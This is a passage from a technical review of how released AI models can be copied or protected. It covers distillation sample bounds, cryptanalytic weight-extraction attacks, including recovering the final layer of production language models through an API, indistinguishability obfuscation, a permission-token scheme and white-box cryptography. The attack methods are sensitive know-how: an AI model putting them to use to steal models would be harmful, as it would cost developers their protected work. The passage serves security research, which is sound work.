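Other evidence suggests that learning can be hard. Even a model of rank 2 can encode the noisy parity problem, in which the answer depends on a secret set of positions in a string of bits. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits at those positions are 1 and 0 otherwise, but random noise flips some of the answers. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can find the secret set from random examples. Golowich and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting the learner choose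 its queries, which the holder of a released model can also do. Carlini and colleagues cite a separate result that networks with random weights become exponentially harder to learn as they get deeper, at least for algorithms that see only averages over many examples.

A trained language model therefore falls somewhere between the extremes, and its position can vary with the subject. No proof shows that efficient distillation must succeed or must fail on a given model. Developers have to rely mostly on experiments, in which student models learn from their teachers' answers.

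### How many answers are enough

Cheng and colleagues prove two results about how many answers a released model can safely give. The first, mentioned earlier, is that an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers can defeat any scheme. If the number of possible inputs is finite, the attacker asks for every answer and stores them in a table. If the inputs vary continuously, the attacker draws them at random and finds the best-fitting function in a class that contains the model. That function's error shrinks towards zero as the number of answers grows.

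The table would not be a practical attack on a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 ten-token prompts. The result rules out a perfect guarantee, but real attackers have limited time and storage.

The second result puts a number on the answers. Let M be a model whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, and let H be a class of functions that contains M. The attacker receives M's answers to N inputs drawn independently at random, then picks the function in H with the smallest squared error on them. Cheng and colleagues show that there is a constant C such that, if

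N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) ÷ ε²,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen function has an average squared error of at most ε on new inputs drawn in the same way.

Here d is the pseudo-dimension of H, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which we can choose a threshold at each input so that functions in H produce every possible pattern of values above and below the thresholds. For linear functions of 999 variables plus a constant, d is 1,000.

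The proof compares each function's error on the sample with its error on new inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/N) for every function in H at once. The true model M has no error on the sample, so the best-fitting function has none either. Its error on new inputs is therefore within this bound, and solving for N gives the formula.

Suppose the credit-scoring model, with d = 1,000, gives scores from 0 to 1. The attacker will accept an average squared error of 0.01 (ε = 0.01), which is a typical error of 0.1 in the score, and wants to succeed with 95% probability (δ = 0.05). The natural logarithm of 1/0.05 is about 3, so N is C × 1,003 ÷ 0.0001, or about 10 million times C.

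Cheng and colleagues do not specify C. The attacker needs 10 million answers if C is 1 and a billion if it is 100. The formula is more useful for showing how N depends on its other inputs. Halving the acceptable error quadruples N, while reducing the chance of failure from 5% to one in a million adds only about 1% to N. For models that answer yes or no, N grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε instead of 1/ε², where ε is now the share of wrong answers.

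Cheng and colleagues conclude that the owner must keep the number of authorised answers below a limit of the same form, with another unspecified constant. But staying below the limit does not make a model safe. If C is 1, the formula gives 10 million answers for the credit-scoring model, while solving the equations takes 1,000 exact answers, so capping users at 9 million would not protect it.

The limit can also be far too strict, because the theorem assumes that the attacker can find the best-fitting function, however much computing that takes. For example, there are only 2^128 pseudorandom functions with 128-bit keys, so their pseudo-dimension is at most 128, and the formula gives about 1.3 million answers for the same ε and δ. A handful of answers will usually fit only one key, but finding that key is computationally infeasible. An attacker who tested a trillion keys a second would need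 about ten billion billion years to try them all.

For large language models, the formula gives enormous values of N. If d were 7 billion, roughly one for each weight in a fairly small model, N would be about 70 trillion times C at the same accuracy. Distillers need far fewer answers. The student that Baral and colleagues trained improved after seeing only 594 of its teacher's answers. It was already a capable language model, and it did not have to match its teacher on every possible input. A cap based on the formula would have been far too high to prevent that distillation.

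### What the distiller already has

The theorem also assumes that the attacker's inputs come from the same source as the inputs the copy will have to handle. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (*Beyond Labeling Oracles*, 2023) tested how much this matters in practice on image and sentence-pair classifiers. They found that attackers' having suitable data of their own mattered more than choosing queries cleverly.

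Their image classifier sorts small pictures into ten categories and gets 95.54% right. A student trained on 10% of the original training images, labelled by the classifier, reached 79.21%, and one trained on 50% reached 92.09%. The researchers then let attackers use the rest of their query budget on other inputs, such as pictures from different collections or random noise. This helped a lot when the attacker had only 1% of the original images, but added at most 1.4% when the attacker had half of them.

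Attackers who have no suitable images can instead make a very large number of queries. One method that generates its own images uses 20 million. Shafran and colleagues estimate that paying people to label the whole image collection would cost about $2,400, so this attack saves money only if each query costs less than 0.012 cents. An attacker who already had 3,000 suitable images could pay up to 80 cents per query. The researchers conclude that people often exaggerate the threat of model theft, because a thief must bear many of the same costs as an honest developer.

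That conclusion depends partly on the provider charging for queries. If the developer releases the classifier to run offline, 20 million queries to a small image model cost little more than the electricity, and the method that needs no data becomes much more attractive.

Shafran and colleagues also trained students on the true labels instead of the classifier's answers, and these students performed about as well and learned about as fast. Full probabilities from the classifier made little difference once the attacker had enough suitable data. The classifier served mainly as a source of labels. Hinton and colleagues had seen a clear benefit from probabilities in their experiment with digits, so this finding may not hold for every student and task.

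It is less reassuring for the developer of a language model. Someone can label a picture of a frog for a few cents, but a page of correct university mathematics takes an expert's time. Shafran and colleagues mention medical data as a case where expensive labels may make extraction worthwhile. A distiller gains most from a teacher when they have plenty of good questions but no good answers.

### Recovering the weights from the answers

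Distillation copies a model's behaviour, but some researchers have tried to work out its actual weights from its answers. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) explain why models with different weights can behave identically. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. A layer of 128 neurons can be ordered in more than 10^215 ways. For common types of neuron, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones also leaves the network's output unchanged. At best, therefore, an attacker can recover a set of weights that differs from the original only by changes of this kind.

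Agreement on a test set shows even less about the weights. Biswas and colleagues reconstructed two small networks using inside information that a real attacker would not have, and the copies matched the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 inputs. When they removed some of that information, the method found the signs of the neurons' weights less accurately, but the copies' predictions still agreed closely with the originals'.

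Carlini and colleagues showed in 2020 that recovering weights can nevertheless be practical for small networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output of such a network changes along straight lines, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on or off, and the bends contain information about the weights. The researchers recovered a network with about 100,000 weights in under an hour, using roughly 3 million queries. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. However, they assumed that the attacker knew the network's architecture, could submit any numbers as input and saw very precise outputs.

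Black-box access already reveals the weights of such a network, up to changes that do not affect its output, so VBB obfuscation would not hide them.

The running time of the 2020 attack grew exponentially with the number of neurons, which made it impractical on large networks. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) reduced this growth to polynomial and tested the method on an image classifier with about 1.2 million weights. The older approach would have had to search 2^256 possibilities, while the new techniques took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. Schneier on Security's *Model Extraction from Neural Networks* (2024) called the work much more theoretical than practical.

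*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) then turned to commercial systems. According to the paper, the earlier attacks do not scale to large language models because these models accept tokens rather than arbitrary numbers, include components such as attention that the attacks could not handle, give outputs of limited precision, and are orders of magnitude larger. The researchers therefore targeted only the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each token in the vocabulary. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered this layer from two of its older models, ada and babbage, for under $20, up to an unknown mixing of the internal numbers. They also found the width of a newer model, gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed.

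The attack relied on optional interface features that let users see some token probabilities and adjust the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. A developer who had released an obfuscated program with the same features could have fixed only future copies. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer, and left open whether such attacks pose a greater threat than distillation.

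Recent attacks on smaller networks require fewer assumptions. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, recovered ReLU networks without knowing the number or size of their layers, but still needed the raw numerical outputs. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, needed only the final label, such as "dog" or "cat". To their knowledge, this is the first complete cryptanalytic attack on trained deep networks that uses only labels. The networks had four or six hidden layers of only 16 neurons each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs, which were random noise rather than real pictures.

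Theorists have also begun to study attention, the component of most language models that determines how much each token influences another. It usually has several parallel units called heads. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that an attacker can recover a single head with a number of queries proportional to the square of the model's width. With several heads, different weights can produce identical answers, so no attacker can always recover the original weights.

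Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, get around this by merging heads that no query could tell apart. For H distinct heads and width d, their method needs exactly 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries. With 32 heads and a width of 4,096, that is about 2.1 billion queries for one attention layer. Their main theorem assumes that outputs are exact and that the attacker can submit any numbers in place of tokens. They extend the method to a one-layer language model under further conditions, but commercial language models typically have dozens of layers.

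## Indistinguishability obfuscation and a model that runs only with permission

An owner can limit how many answers a user gets by requiring permission for every input, but only if the user cannot edit that requirement out of the program. Cheng and colleagues argue that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) could prevent such editing. iO is weaker than virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation, and the impossibility proofs for VBB do not rule out iO.

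### What iO hides

Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants*, illustrate iO with two ways of computing x² − y²:

- Program A squares x, squares y and subtracts.
- Program B works out x + y and x − y, then multiplies them.

If x is 5 and y is 3, A computes 25 − 9 and B computes 8 × 2, and both return 16. If someone publishes an obfuscated version of one of these programs, iO ensures that nobody can efficiently tell which one was obfuscated.

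More exactly, let O be an efficient obfuscator that preserves what programs compute. It is an indistinguishability obfuscator if, for any two circuits C₀ and C₁ that have the same size and agree on every input, and any efficient algorithm D that outputs one bit, the difference

| Pr[D(O(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[D(O(C₁)) = 1] |

is negligible. The sizes have to match. A multiplies twice and B only once, so B needs some idle gates as padding before the guarantee covers the pair.

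iO can sometimes hide a secret, even though its definition does not mention secrets. Suppose a simple password check stores the password p and compares it with the user's input x. A more careful check stores f(p) and compares it with f(x), where f is easy to compute, hard to reverse, and never gives two inputs the same output. The two checks behave identically. An attack that extracted p from an obfuscated simple check would also have to work on an obfuscated careful check of the same size, because otherwise it would tell the two apart, which iO rules out. But anyone can build the careful check from f(p) alone, so the attack would reverse f. So iO protects the password even if the developer started with the simple check.

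In other cases iO hides nothing. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) considers ordered binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that read the bits of an input in a fixed order and end in yes or no. Every function has exactly one smallest diagram, and a computer can find it efficiently from any other reasonably small diagram for that function. An obfuscator that outputs the smallest diagram satisfies the definition of iO perfectly, because it turns any two diagrams for the same function into the same diagram. Yet the smallest diagram for a password check reveals the password bit by bit.

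### As good as any equivalent program

Goldwasser and Rothblum proposed a definition that makes the guarantee easier to interpret. An obfuscator O is "best-possible" if, for every efficient algorithm L that tries to learn something from an obfuscated program, there is an efficient simulator S with the following property. For any two circuits C₁ and C₂ of the same size that compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell L(O(C₁)) from S(C₂). So whatever leaks from the obfuscated program would also leak from any other program of that size that computes the same function.

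They proved that, for efficient obfuscators, this is equivalent to iO. If O is an indistinguishability obfuscator, the simulator can obfuscate C₂ and run L on the result. Since O(C₁) and O(C₂) are indistinguishable, L's outputs on them are too. The converse follows from the case where L outputs the program it receives, because O(C₁) and O(C₂) are then both indistinguishable from S(C₂), and so from each other.

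This would help a developer who believed that some program could give a model's answers while hiding its weights. The developer could pad the model to that program's size and apply iO, without having to find the program. But if every program of that size reveals the weights, the obfuscated model does too. This is the case for the small ReLU networks discussed earlier, because attackers can work out their weights from answers alone.

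Goldwasser and Rothblum also show that iO guarantees little by itself. If P equalled NP (if every problem with easily checked solutions were also easy to solve), an obfuscator could efficiently replace any program with the smallest equivalent one. This would be perfect iO for all circuits, even though attackers could forge any digital signature. They further prove that no efficient iO for general circuits can withstand attackers with unlimited computing power unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists think very unlikely.

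### A token for every input

Cheng and colleagues call their proposal OML, for open-access, monetizable and loyal. It turns a model M into a released artefact, M_oml, that takes an input x together with a permission token p. To get a token, the user computes h(x), a value tied to the input, such as a cryptographic commitment, and sends it to the owner. If the owner approves, it returns the token

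p_x = σ(h(x), k),

where k is the owner's secret key and σ is the method of issuing tokens, for instance a digital signature. The user then runs the model on their own machine.

The artefact must meet three conditions, in which d measures the distance between two answers:

- Fidelity. With the right token, d(M_oml(x, p_x), M(x)) ≤ ε_utility.
- Protection. With an invalid token, d(M_oml(x, p), M(x)) > ε_robust, where ε_robust is larger than ε_utility.
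- Overhead. Running M_oml takes at most 1 + ε_overhead times as long as running M.

If ε_overhead is 0.1, an answer that used to take 10 seconds may take 11.

With this arrangement, the owner would receive only h(x), so it could count a hospital's questions but not read the case descriptions in them. However, Cheng and colleagues also want tokens to enforce safety rules, and the owner can't judge from h(x) alone whether a question is acceptable. The hospital would also have to contact the owner about every new case, so the model would no longer work fully offline.

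### Two ways to win

Cheng and colleagues define security with two games. In both, the attacker holds M_oml and may obtain tokens for up to N inputs.

In the extraction game described earlier, the attacker must produce a separate model M′ that needs no tokens, and wins if M′(x*) is within ε_utility of M(x*) on a fresh input x*. The attacker may extract M′ from the program or train it on the N answers, so the game covers both ways a released model can leak.

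In the forgery game, the attacker sees x* first and must produce a token p* for it. The attacker wins if M_oml(x*, p*) is within ε_utility of M(x*). As before, resistance means that attackers with limited time rarely win.

These games make sense only for models whose answers are hard to guess. Suppose a screening model answers "healthy" for 95% of patients. A program that always prints "healthy" wins the extraction game 95% of the time, and its author never needs to open M_oml.

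### A check that the user can delete

The obvious design is a wrapper around the model:

M_oml(x, p) = M(x) if p is a valid signature on h(x), and otherwise nothing.

The program checks signatures with a public key, so it does not contain the owner's secret key. If the signature scheme is sound, nobody can win the forgery game. But the file still contains a working copy of M behind a single conditional step. As Cheng and colleagues point out, someone who can edit the code can remove that step and keep the model. This wins the extraction game with N = 0, however strong the signature scheme is.

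They conclude that a developer must combine the check with the model's computation so thoroughly that removing the check breaks the model. Their theorem relies on indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) to do this.

### Does iO make the check permanent?

The construction begins with nearly the same wrapper:

C(x, p) = M(x) if p is a valid signature on h(x), and otherwise Noise(x).

Noise is any useless answer, such as a fixed value. The owner publishes O(C), the obfuscated wrapper, and keeps the signing key. The theorem is that this scheme resists both extraction and forgery if iO exists for this class of models and nobody can forge the signatures.

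The forgery argument is sound apart from some details. O(C) behaves exactly like C, so a token that produces a good answer must have passed the signature check, and an attacker who made such a token without permission has forged a signature. The argument also requires that the noise does not happen to be close to the right answer, and that attackers cannot find two inputs with the same h(x), since a token for one would then work for the other.

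The argument about extraction has a larger gap, because it assumes that a circuit with an inseparable check and model exists. Cheng and colleagues compare C with a second circuit, C′, that behaves identically but mixes the check and the model together. By iO, nobody can tell O(C) from O(C′), so a method that removes the check from one would also remove it from the other. They call this a contradiction because the two parts of C′ are supposed to be inseparable. But iO does not provide such a circuit, and if none exists, the attacker's method works on both.

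A small example shows that the gap matters. Suppose a class contains every wrapper whose model is a linear function, all with the same noise and public key. An "obfuscator" could print the model's coefficients in a standard order, followed by a standard signature check. Every input has some valid token, so two of these wrappers can behave identically only if their coefficients match, and then their printed programs are the same. This is perfect iO for the class, for the same reason as with the decision diagrams, but it reveals the whole model. So iO for a class of models, which is all the theorem requires, does not ensure extraction resistance, even if the owner never issues a token.

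An obfuscator that covered all circuits would have to meet the stricter test of making the wrapper indistinguishable from every equivalent circuit of the same size, including any that hid the model well. A proof would still have to show that such a circuit exists. Cryptographers who use iO often solve this kind of problem by designing special keys, but this theorem assumes only ordinary signatures.

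### A model that three answers give away

Suppose the hiding problem were solved completely. Imagine that a lender scores applicants on two facts, u and v, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

M(u, v) = 0.2 + 0.5u + 0.3v.

An attacker can solve for the coefficients, as with the larger credit-scoring model discussed earlier. With tokens for the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the attacker gets the answers 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, which are enough to build an exact copy that needs no tokens. With this copy, the attacker wins the extraction game every time without forging anything or looking at the code.

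The theorem therefore needs a cap on the number of authorised answers, but its statement doesn't include one. Cheng and colleagues prove in the sample-size result discussed earlier that a cap is necessary.

Even a cap of two would not fully protect the lender. After the first two answers, the attacker knows everything but the coefficient of v. If scores always lie between 0 and 1, that coefficient must be between −0.2 and 0.3. The attacker can guess the midpoint, 0.05, and get a copy that is wrong by 0.25v. If an error of up to 0.1 is acceptable, the copy works for every applicant whose v is 0.4 or less, which is 40% of applicants if v is evenly spread.

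The theorem also needs either a stronger hiding property than iO or a separate argument about the particular program. A VBB-style guarantee that held against attackers with some tokens would be enough. The attacker would then learn nothing useful beyond the N authorised answers, because black-box access to C yields only noise without a valid token. But C closely resembles the filter functions that Goldwasser and Kalai studied, some of which no obfuscator can protect in this way.

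A suitable cap may be hard to choose in practice. The hospital's software team wanted 10,000 answers to train a student model, and the doctors might easily need that many themselves. A cap that stopped the team would then stop the doctors as well.

### What iO assumes

Until 2020, every known construction of iO depended on an assumption that researchers had invented for the purpose, and cryptanalysts broke several of these. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* instead used four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons:

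- Learning with errors (LWE). Nobody can efficiently tell a list of linear equations with small random errors from random numbers.
- Learning parity with noise (LPN). The same holds if most of the equations are exact but a small random share are completely wrong.
- A very simple pseudorandom generator. Some function stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits.
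- SXDH. This concerns two groups, which are number systems with one operation, linked by a function called a bilinear map. In each group, someone who sees g^x and g^y cannot tell g^(xy) from a random element.

All four must have subexponential security. This means that for some constant c above zero, an attacker with running time T = 2^(λ^c) has an advantage of at most about 1/T. Here λ is the security parameter, which sets the size of the keys and secrets.

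Researchers have since shortened the list of assumptions. In 2022, Jain, Lin and Sahai, who also wrote the 2020 paper, removed LWE and used a different assumption about bilinear maps. Ragavan and colleagues then built iO from bilinear maps and variants of LPN.

All of these constructions use bilinear maps, which a large quantum computer could break. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, say the main pressing question in the field is whether any iO can withstand quantum computers. The current candidates based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, all depend on new assumptions, many of them already broken. Branco and colleagues narrowed the problem by showing that a suitable obfuscator for pseudorandom functions would be enough, if LWE is subexponentially hard even for quantum computers.

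### The 2026 algorithm for 3-SAT

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about 3-SAT. In a 3-SAT problem, the solver must decide whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three of them. The hypothesis held that this takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post, gives the running time of the new algorithm as roughly 2 to the power of

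n × log log n ÷ √(log n),

multiplied by an unspecified constant in the exponent. The algorithm also handles conditions on any fixed number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation.

The assumptions behind iO do not include the hypothesis, and the new algorithm is too slow to contradict them. With a million variables, base-2 logarithms and the unspecified constant set to 1, the exponent in its running time is about 970,000. For a secret of a million bits, subexponential security with c = ½ requires only that attacks take about 2^1,000 steps.

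The result does limit how strong the pseudorandom generator can be. Each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits, so finding the seed is a satisfiability problem with one variable per seed bit. Breaking such a generator therefore cannot require time 2^(cn), but iO does not depend on that level of hardness.

A better attack on structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes cryptography more efficient, would affect some iO constructions more than others. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) describes one candidate for quantum-resistant iO that relies on a new variant of LWE and on NTRU, a structured-lattice assumption. A good enough attack on NTRU would undermine that candidate's security proof. It would not directly affect the 2020 construction, which uses LWE without the extra structure, or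 the 2022 version, which has no lattice assumption.

### What iO costs

Cheng and colleagues use iO as a theoretical reference point and do not recommend it for practical use. In *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation* (2014), Apon, Huang and colleagues obfuscated a program that checks a 16-bit password. This took about 7 hours on a rented machine with 32 processor cores and produced 31 gigabytes of output. Testing one password then took about 3 hours.

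Machina iO, a team supported by the Ethereum Foundation, is building newer software. According to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter from the Zero Knowledge podcast, obfuscating a circuit with 4 bits can take more than 6 hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. If those are input bits, the circuit has only 16 possible inputs, and a table of its outputs could replace the obfuscated circuit without revealing anything more.

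The prototype was also incomplete. According to Suegami's *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)*, it supported only linear operations on encrypted data and encrypted a built-in key instead of the whole circuit. Its security settings may also have been too optimistic. The team's 2026 roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, set a target of 64 input bits for the third quarter and called this the first practical iO beyond the scale of a lookup table.

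In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) describe the design behind this work and write that iO "remains far from practical". Many iO constructions start from functional encryption, in which a special key lets its holder learn one function of the encrypted data and nothing else. Earlier methods turned this into iO by running the encryption procedure again, in encrypted form, for every input bit. Diamond iO uses matrix multiplication instead, which the researchers estimate makes this step at least 2^118 times faster.

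By the paper's estimates, the improved step takes less than 10^−31 per cent of the total time to run the obfuscated program, so even if that step took only a nanosecond, the whole run would take more than 10^24 seconds, or about 30 million billion years. The design also relies on two non-standard variants of LWE and covers general circuits only in an idealised model.

A language model is far larger than any of these test programs. A model with 7 billion weights performs roughly 7 billion multiplications for each token, which is more than a trillion logic gates if each multiplication takes a few hundred. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reports that one early line of iO constructions produced programs whose size grew as s^10.92, where s is the size of the original, and that this was later improved to s^5. For a trillion gates, s^5 is 10^60.

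Long inputs are another problem. Security proofs for iO usually compare two programs one input at a time, so the required level of security doubles with each extra input bit. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17,000 bits. If breaking the underlying assumptions takes time 2^(λ^½), where λ is the security parameter, then λ must be at least 17,000², or 289 million. Cryptographers usually use values such as 128 or 256.

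Recent theoretical work avoids this loss for pairs of programs whose equivalence has a short mathematical proof. The same review reports that, for those pairs, the computation needed to obfuscate and run a program can grow only slightly faster than the combined size of the program and the proof. This is much better than s^5, but it is only a growth rate. A trillion-gate program would still need at least a trillion times the computation required to protect a single gate.

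## Hiding a key in software that the user holds

Nobody can yet obfuscate a language model, but software can hide a single password quite well. A Unix computer stores only a hash of each user's password. The hash works like the value f(p) in the careful password check described earlier. A thief who copies it can test guesses against it but has no quick way to work out the password.

### Locks that keep keyless users out

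Cryptographers call a password check a point function because it outputs 1 for only one input. Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai (2004) showed that a program containing only the password's hash meets the virtual black-box (VBB) definition if the hash function behaves like an ideal random function. Wee (2005), in *On obfuscating point functions*, replaced the ideal random function with a one-to-one function that is very hard to reverse. An attacker who holds the program can then do little better than try likely passwords one after another, which is called a dictionary attack.

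The password still has to be hard to guess. If a hospital chooses one of 10 million likely passwords and an attacker can test 10,000 a second, the search takes less than 17 minutes. A random 128-bit key avoids this problem.

A developer who releases a model wants a program that returns more than a 1 when given the right key. *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output* (2008) studies programs that return a longer stored secret on one correct input. Lock, from the impossibility proof, is one example. For a model, the stored secret could be the key that decrypts the weights file.

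If the weights are encrypted, someone without the key, such as the former contractor in the hospital example, cannot get any answers to train a student model on.

Encrypting the weights does very little against a keyholder, who can copy the decrypted weights from memory or just pass on the key. In *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation*, Chow, Eisen and colleagues (2002) point out that any key a program takes as input is completely exposed to attack software with full privileges on the same machine. They proposed instead building the key into the program in a form that never reveals it.

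### Merging the key into tables

White-box cryptography is the attempt to hide a cipher's key from someone who holds and runs the code. Chow and colleagues assume the attacker has full access to the program, even while it runs. An ordinary cipher has no defence in this setting because its key has to be in memory at some point, where a simple debugging tool can show it.

Their example was AES, a standard cipher that scrambles 16 bytes at a time. With a 128-bit key it works in ten rounds, each of which mixes in part of the key, replaces every byte according to a public substitution table S, and moves and combines the bytes. Chow and colleagues turned these operations into lookup tables. For a secret key byte k, one table lists the value of

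T(x) = S(x ⊕ k)

for each of the 256 possible bytes x. The program then looks up T(x) and never handles k itself. But S is public, so anyone can easily work out k from the table. The designers therefore scrambled the tables with random codes.

To see how the codes help, suppose one step adds a secret digit k to its input and keeps the last digit of the sum. If k is 3, the table for inputs 0 to 9 is 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 0, 1, 2, which reveals k. A random secret code then replaces each digit in the table with another. For every possible k, some code would produce the same scrambled table, so an attacker can learn nothing about k from the table alone.

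The next table has to undo the code. If X is the first step, Y is the next one and G is the code, the program stores the two tables G ∘ X and Y ∘ G⁻¹, where ∘ means that the operation on the right happens first. Running one after the other gives

(Y ∘ G⁻¹) ∘ (G ∘ X) = Y ∘ X,

which is the correct result, although G appears nowhere in the program.

A single table listing the output for every possible input would hide the key as well as any program could, but Chow and colleagues calculate that it would take up about 5.4 × 10^39 bytes. They instead use many small tables, which take up 770,048 bytes in total. They also encode the input and output of the whole cipher, so the surrounding application has to supply encoded inputs and decode the outputs. This makes it harder to extract the tables and use them elsewhere.

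Chow and colleagues conjectured that no perfect long-term defence exists, and recommended replacing the software regularly so that each version had to keep the key hidden for only a limited time. The main use they had in mind was protecting films, music and books sold online, which is also the subject of their companion paper on an older cipher, *A White-Box DES Implementation for DRM Applications*. An attacker who kept decrypting films on one compromised machine would do fairly little damage, but one who published the key could unlock films for everyone.

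Chow and colleagues were not writing about models, and their reasoning does not carry over well to distillation, because a distiller needs only one machine that runs the model.

### How long the keys stayed hidden

Researchers broke the DES version soon after its publication and the AES version after about two years. *Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation* (Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi, 2005), presented in 2004, showed how to recover the whole 128-bit key in fewer than 2^30 steps, or about a billion. Trying every key would take up to 2^128. Each table revealed little on its own, as its designers had intended, but tables that work together reveal information about the codes between them.

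Attacks of this type used to require detailed knowledge of how a program stored its data, which often meant taking the program apart by hand. *White-Box Cryptography* (Bos, Hubain and colleagues, 2017) describes an automated analysis that requires neither knowledge of the tables nor laborious reverse engineering. It uses statistical methods developed for finding keys from a chip's power consumption. Designers could therefore no longer rely on tedious manual work to deter attackers.

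Companies continued to sell white-box products. WhibOx's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (2017) describes growing demand for protecting media and mobile payments, and says some companies had developed their own designs, whose security depended on keeping the methods secret. The contest tested such designs in public. Designers submitted source code containing a hidden key, without having to explain how the code worked, and attackers tried to recover the key.

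| Year | Algorithm | Entries | How long they lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES | 94 | 86% fell in less than a day; the best lasted 28 days |
| 2019 | AES | 27 | Three outlasted the contest but fell some weeks later |
| 2021 | ECDSA | 97 | All fell within 35 hours |
| 2024 | ECDSA | 47 | All fell; the best lasted almost five days |

Goubin, Rivain and Wang (2020), in *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks*, report that attackers in the 2017 WhibOx contest mostly used automated analysis. They also broke the three designs that survived the 2019 contest themselves. They say that by then every public white-box design had been broken and no provably secure one existed.

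The later contests switched to ECDSA, a widely used method for digital signatures. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens et al., 2022) found that automated attacks could recover nearly all of the 2021 keys, and that one group of related methods worked on 72% of the entries. In 2024, the most successful team recovered 46 keys (WhibOx, 2024). A developer would need to hide a signing key in this way if it wanted the user's machine to issue permission tokens offline, but not if it issued them from its own server.

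The contests may make white-box cryptography look somewhat weaker than it is in commercial use. The 2019 rules limited each program to 20 megabytes and one second of runtime, and designers could not replace an entry after a few days or tie it to a particular device. Alpirez Bock, Amadori and colleagues (2020) suspect in *On the Security Goals of White-Box Cryptography* that programs tied to hardware would last longer, and they propose a contest to test this.

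Replacing the key regularly would help a film service more than a model developer. A film service can encrypt next month's releases with a new key. If an attacker recovers the key to a model's weights, a new key protects only future versions, and the weights already downloaded stay readable.

### A perfect cipher would still decrypt the weights

Even if someone invented a white-box version of AES that nobody could break, it would hide only the key. The weights it decrypted would still appear in memory.

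The problem is made worse by speed, because white-box programs run much more slowly than ordinary ones and a model with 7 billion two-byte weights takes up 14 gigabytes, or 875 million AES blocks. For other large files, Chow and colleagues suggest using the white-box program only to decrypt a second key, which ordinary software then uses to decrypt the content. But the second key then appears in memory too.

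A developer could try to keep the weights coded throughout, like the intermediate values in the tables. But then the model's arithmetic would have to work on coded numbers, so the developer would have to change the network as well as the cipher.

### Copying the program instead of the key

A user can copy a whole decryption program and give it to someone else without ever finding the key inside it. Cryptographers call this code lifting. Chow and colleagues had noticed the risk and intended their codes around the cipher to reduce it.

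Alpirez Bock and colleagues argue that hiding the key does little without protection against code lifting. They give the example of an "encryption" program that returns every message unchanged, and so protects nothing, even though it contains a key hidden so well that nobody can extract it. *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021) makes the same point about schemes that resist only key extraction. It reports an industry-wide break of software for IEEE 1735, a standard for encrypting chip designs so that a customer's design tools can use the designs without revealing them to the customer. Some of that software used white-box cryptography.

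Alpirez Bock and colleagues note that even VBB obfuscation does not prevent code lifting, because a copy of a perfectly obfuscated program works as well as the original. A thief can therefore use a copy of a released model as a teacher if it requires no key, or if the thief copies the key too. The thief can query the copy and train a student on its answers without seeing the weights.

### What the weaker goals would do for a model

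Researchers have proposed several more modest goals for white-box programs. They defined these goals for ciphers, so what each would do for a released model is an inference from the definitions, not a finding of the papers.

One-wayness means that someone who holds an encryption program cannot use it to decrypt. Alpirez Bock and colleagues point out that a one-way program can still leak seriously. Suppose a program encrypts half of each message with a well-hidden key and the other half with a key that anyone can read in the code. It is one-way, because nobody can recover a whole message, but half of every message is exposed. A related goal is that a decryption program should not help anyone to encrypt. For a model, this could stop a user from forging an update that the program would accept as the developer's. Neither goal hinders a distiller, who wants to run the model from question to answer,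 as every other user does.

An incompressible program is very large and stops working if someone removes part of it or tries to shrink it, so any working copy is also very large. *The Blob* (2020) describes the aim as ensuring that an attacker cannot easily make a much smaller version, even if nothing prevents copying the full one. It adds that published ways of hiding the key of a standard cipher do not provably achieve this.

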